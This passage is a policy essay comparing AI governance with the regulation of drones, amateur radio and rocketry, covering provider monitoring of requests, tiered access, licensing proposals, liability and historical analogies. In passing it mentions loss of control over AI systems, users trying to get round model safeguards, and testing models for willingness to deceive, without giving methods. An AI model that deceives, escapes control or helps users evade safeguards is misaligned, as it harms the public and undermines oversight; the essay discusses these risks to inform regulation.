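The worst thing a hobbyist could plausibly do by accident is bring down an airliner, and no hobbyist has done so. The aircraft that drones struck near Daytona and over Los Angeles both landed safely. AI companies worry about much larger harms. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that by 2023 and 2024 it was clear to the company that AI might one day be able to produce biological weapons that threatened millions of people. He thinks AI already poses a danger from hacking and that the biological danger may soon follow.

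A sceptic can fairly answer that an AI system doesn't supply a laboratory, materials or practical skill, and that the AI-assisted attacks that came to light in the past year look like ordinary theft and espionage done faster. But the number of people that rules can acceptably let through depends on how much harm each of them could do. A hundred reckless drone pilots might break some windscreens, but even one person who made a biological weapon would be too many.

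Clubs can police their members partly because other people see or hear what the members do. Someone using AI at home has no such witnesses, and any victim may be in another country and notice nothing for weeks.

Copying is harder to deal with, because anyone can duplicate a model's weights in seconds, whereas a drone maker has to build each drone. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, ranks dangerous technologies by how easily an outsider can detect them. Nuclear weapons are the easiest because enrichment plants are large and visible from satellites. Biological weapons are in the middle because a maker may have to order suspicious DNA or run trials. Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Energy Department, ranks AI as the hardest to detect because a computer running a model looks like any other.

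He overstates this for training, which takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. For running a finished model, he seems right.

AI has too many users for some of the hobbies' methods to work. Amateur radio has up to 250 volunteer monitors for about 735,000 licence holders, or one for every 2,900. More than a billion people use AI, and at that ratio they would need about 340,000 monitors. Software can do most of the monitoring, as it does for AI providers now, but even if only one user in 100,000 intended serious harm, there would be 10,000 such users.

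AI also changes faster than regulators have updated the rules for hobby technologies. Amodei points out that AI models could hardly program four years ago and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. The amateur radio exam gets new questions about every four years. Congress told the FAA to integrate civil drones into the national airspace by the end of September 2015, but the agency's first general rules for commercial drones came almost a year late. Ravich writes that conscientious companies held back during the wait while unscrupulous ones made money.

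Some hobby rules have stayed useful, though. The duty to give a call sign has outlasted spark transmitters, valves and the Morse test because it concerns what the operator does. The FCC's ban on scanners that receive the old mobile phone channels is tied to a particular technology, and it remains in force even though the phone networks it protected are gone. Rules for AI that name a behaviour, such as breaking into a network without the owner's permission, should stay useful longer than rules that name a model size.

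The rules for these hobbies offer almost no guidance on harm that no user caused. A drone goes where its pilot steers it, apart from the occasional fault. But two of the four dangers that Amodei wants the law to cover, loss of control over AI systems and automated research that speeds up the other dangers, can arise without a malicious or careless customer. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that the basic risk is institutions using machines they cannot control. Aircraft certification is a better model for that problem than any hobby licence.

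### What a hosted provider can see

The differences so far mostly make AI harder to govern, but hosted AI is much easier to govern in one respect, because the provider sees every request. A drone maker loses sight of its product once it is sold, and a radio regulator hears only the transmissions its monitors happen to pick up.

This changes the worked example. A provider that requires an identity check before it helps with hacking has no unregistered 10%, because anyone who skips the check gets no help from it. The provider also knows the total number of requests, which the FAA has never known for drone flights. The fourth claim holds for hosted models and even understates the case, since the provider has better tools than any hobby regulator.

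*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) builds on this advantage. It proposes that providers scan users' requests and the model's replies, give access to virologists and others with a genuine need once they are verified, and ban anyone caught trying to get round the safeguards. A banned user would have to get past the identity check again to return.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would apply such checks according to a model's power:

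- Models for learning would be open to anyone, including anonymous users.
- Models for research and experiment would require registration, and providers would record their use.
- The most capable models would go only to vetted organisations, with full logging.

This approach is close to how rocketry works, where anyone can buy a small motor but only a certified flyer can buy a large one. It spares most users the loss of privacy that a universal check would cause. But a laboratory can measure a rocket motor's fixed impulse, whereas a model's abilities are hard to estimate and depend partly on the tools users connect to it. Mid-tier models also reach the level of the previous year's top models every few months, which doesn't happen with motors.

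An episode in June 2026 tested how much it helps that an AI provider can see the requests it receives. Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The government feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's view. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the company could not easily restrict use by nationality, so it shut the models off for everybody.

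*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and that Anthropic restored Fable worldwide after about two weeks. No regulator could have grounded every drone of one model so quickly, or returned them all to service. Although Anthropic could see every request, it did not know its customers well enough to apply a rule based on citizenship. An identity check would have solved that problem but would not have revealed what customers planned to do with the answers.

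The advantage also lasts only while the hosted model is much better than what people can download. A malicious user whom a provider turns away can lie, give up or switch to an open-weight model. If open-weight models keep trailing hosted ones by four to seven months, a refusal delays that user by about that long. The delay helps mainly if defenders use it to repair their systems.

### Licensing the companies

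Only a few companies train the strongest models, so some people favor licensing those companies instead of their customers. The nearest equivalent in the hobbies is the FCC's approval of radios before sale.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress in 2023 for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar proposal soon afterwards.

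Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, argued against licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The FCC issues and oversees more than three million licences, and Wheeler had watched commercial licences shift from protecting the public to protecting the companies that held them. He wrote that licences inherently shut out competitors, so leading AI companies that asked for licensing would be asking for a "golden ticket". He preferred a new agency that would set standards for the effects of all AI products, large or small. The FCC does this for anything that emits a radio signal, including the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo, without telling the manufacturer how to design it.

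Wheeler's objection about competition applies less well to AI than it seems. A broadcasting licence gives one company exclusive use of a scarce frequency, whereas an amateur radio licence goes to anyone who passes the exam and has not made anyone rich. Whether a licence for AI developers would entrench the largest ones would depend on how much it cost to qualify.

His practical objection has become stronger. He compared people who run open models outside a licensing system to pirate radio stations. The FCC found one such station, a laptop and a cheap transmitter, in the attic of a Brooklyn tenement. In early 2024 he could describe open models as less powerful but good enough for many uses, but they are now only months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. They are also harder to find than a pirate station. The FCC can drive around with direction-finding equipment until it locates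 a station's broadcast, but a model on a private computer sends out no signal to trace.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines four ways to regulate AI (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) and finds practical difficulties with each. Its summary for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that licensing would need a dedicated agency and agreed tests, which could take years to set up. Licensing might also burden small developers most and hinder useful safety research. The lack of agreed tests is now less of a problem for hacking, where AISI's simulated networks give clear results, but it is still a serious one for other dangers, such as a model's willingness to deceive.

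Since then, writers have disagreed about what to license or regulate. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would license the engineers who build commercial AI products and have them set standards and police one another, as doctors do. This proposal is the most like an amateur radio licence and has the same gap, because it would cover engineers at companies but not a criminal who modifies a downloaded model. Ball (2025) and co-author Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, would regulate large developers as organisations rather than particular models or uses.

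Others want each model to require approval, and usually compare AI with aviation or medicine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the FAA's certification of aircraft as a guide for controlling training, the release of weights and access over the internet. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes combining technical, ethical and legal checks into a single score that serves as a licence to operate, which would be backed by insurance and could be withdrawn. According to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton called in October 2026 for an approval process like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

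Amodei also favours an approach based on the FAA's. He would require outside experts to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and let the government block any that failed. Koonin doubts that such tests can work. He argues that the FDA judges a discrete product with a known composition, while people can use an AI model for almost anything and the technology changes too fast for a fixed test. Amodei's answer is to test only for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. That makes the task manageable but leaves fraud, harassment and other everyday misuse to ordinary law.

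Koonin also objects that a developer could escape supervision. Banks submit to it because they need a charter, deposit insurance and an account at the central bank. An AI company needs none of these, and could move abroad or publish its weights. But the largest American developers depend on American data centres, chips and customers, so they would find leaving expensive. The objection is stronger for developers elsewhere, because an American licence would not cover them.

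Meanwhile, the federal government has drifted into something like licensing without passing a law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to share new models with federal testers. Koonin notes that the order may not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. Later that month, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that compulsory licensing had arrived anyway, since the government had cut off Fable and OpenAI was apparently limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. It objected most sharply that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. By contrast, amateur radio candidates can read every possible exam question in advance.

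By December, Congress had three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring approval before any advanced model is released. The draft SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In hacking tests, AI models went from failing AISI's small practice network to beating its hardest one in less than nine months.

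Some companies prefer to regulate themselves. In October 2026 several of them and the White House released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it in many ways but thought it left important questions open. A handful of developers who watch one another closely meet some of the conditions for self-policing far better than a billion users do, but a voluntary commitment still needs a penalty for breaking it.

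### Free entry and punishment afterwards

Ravich argued that the law should allow commercial drones by default instead of requiring a licence, deal with careless and malicious operators case by case after the event, and make those who wanted restrictions prove the need. Requiring advance permission drove companies to test abroad, with DHL taking its delivery tests to Germany, Amazon going to Canada and Google to Australia. The FAA has since moved partly towards his position by allowing routine night flights and some flights over people without a waiver.

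Punishing people afterwards requires catching them. FAA penalties in 2025 averaged about $4.50 per flight above the mapped altitude near airports, which is hardly a deterrent. Ravich criticised registration on the grounds that unscrupulous and anonymous operators have no reason to comply, but anonymity also protects them from his preferred remedy.

In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell described when lawsuits after an accident work better than rules made beforehand. Lawsuits work well when the people taking the risk understand it better than the government does, but badly when those people couldn't pay for the damage or would probably never be sued. The Los Angeles drone pilot had to pay $147,000 for the plane he hit, which a court could reasonably expect to collect. But no individual hacker could repay a billion dollars, and many operate from countries that won't extradite them.

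AI developers know more about their models than any regulator, they are easy to find, and the largest can afford to pay for a great deal of harm. The argument for allowing free entry and punishing harm afterwards therefore suits developers better than users, unless the possible damage exceeds what even a large company could pay.

### Lessons from older technologies

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that drew on nuclear history for AI governance. Critics often attack proposals based on this comparison because the technologies differ. Hatz accepts that they do but still finds the comparison useful, because it supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry between states, identifies approaches that failed and makes radical proposals easier to consider. By that standard, failures in hobby regulation, such as CB licensing, can be useful even where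 the successes don't transfer.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, studied nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering for RAND. He concluded that none was a perfect match for AI but that each held lessons, and that governing physical technologies differs greatly from governing non-physical ones. Of the four, encryption is probably the closest to an open-weight model. Until the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software much like weapons and restricted its export. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program that let anyone encrypt their email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of the rules.

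Encryption mainly protects its users, however, so its spread did far less damage than officials had feared. A model that can break into networks is useful to both defenders and attackers, so its spread may not turn out as well.

Another common objection is that nuclear technology had a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, while AI has none. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that states also disagreed about where the nuclear line lay, and that most proliferation crises arose from this disagreement. In a smaller case, ATF and the rocketry associations spent nine years in court over the line between burning and exploding. The lack of an obvious line for AI is a reason to expect a long argument, but it does not make a rule impossible.

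The history of printing bears on who gets to set the limits. In McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us* (2025), the legal scholar Ali Ekber Cinar says that people in early modern England needed both money and a direct connection to the technology to influence the rules on printing, and that preventing monopoly and censorship depended on involving a broader range of people. In 1557 the Crown gave the Stationers' Company, the London book trade's guild, control over most printing in England and the power to search for illegal presses. The guild had a strong incentive to pursue unlicensed printers because they were its competitors.

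AI companies are in a similar position. After the dispute over Fable, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious flaws in a model's safeguards are, and a shared plan for responding to them. These companies understand the problem better than almost anyone, but they also sell the products whose safeguards would be rated.
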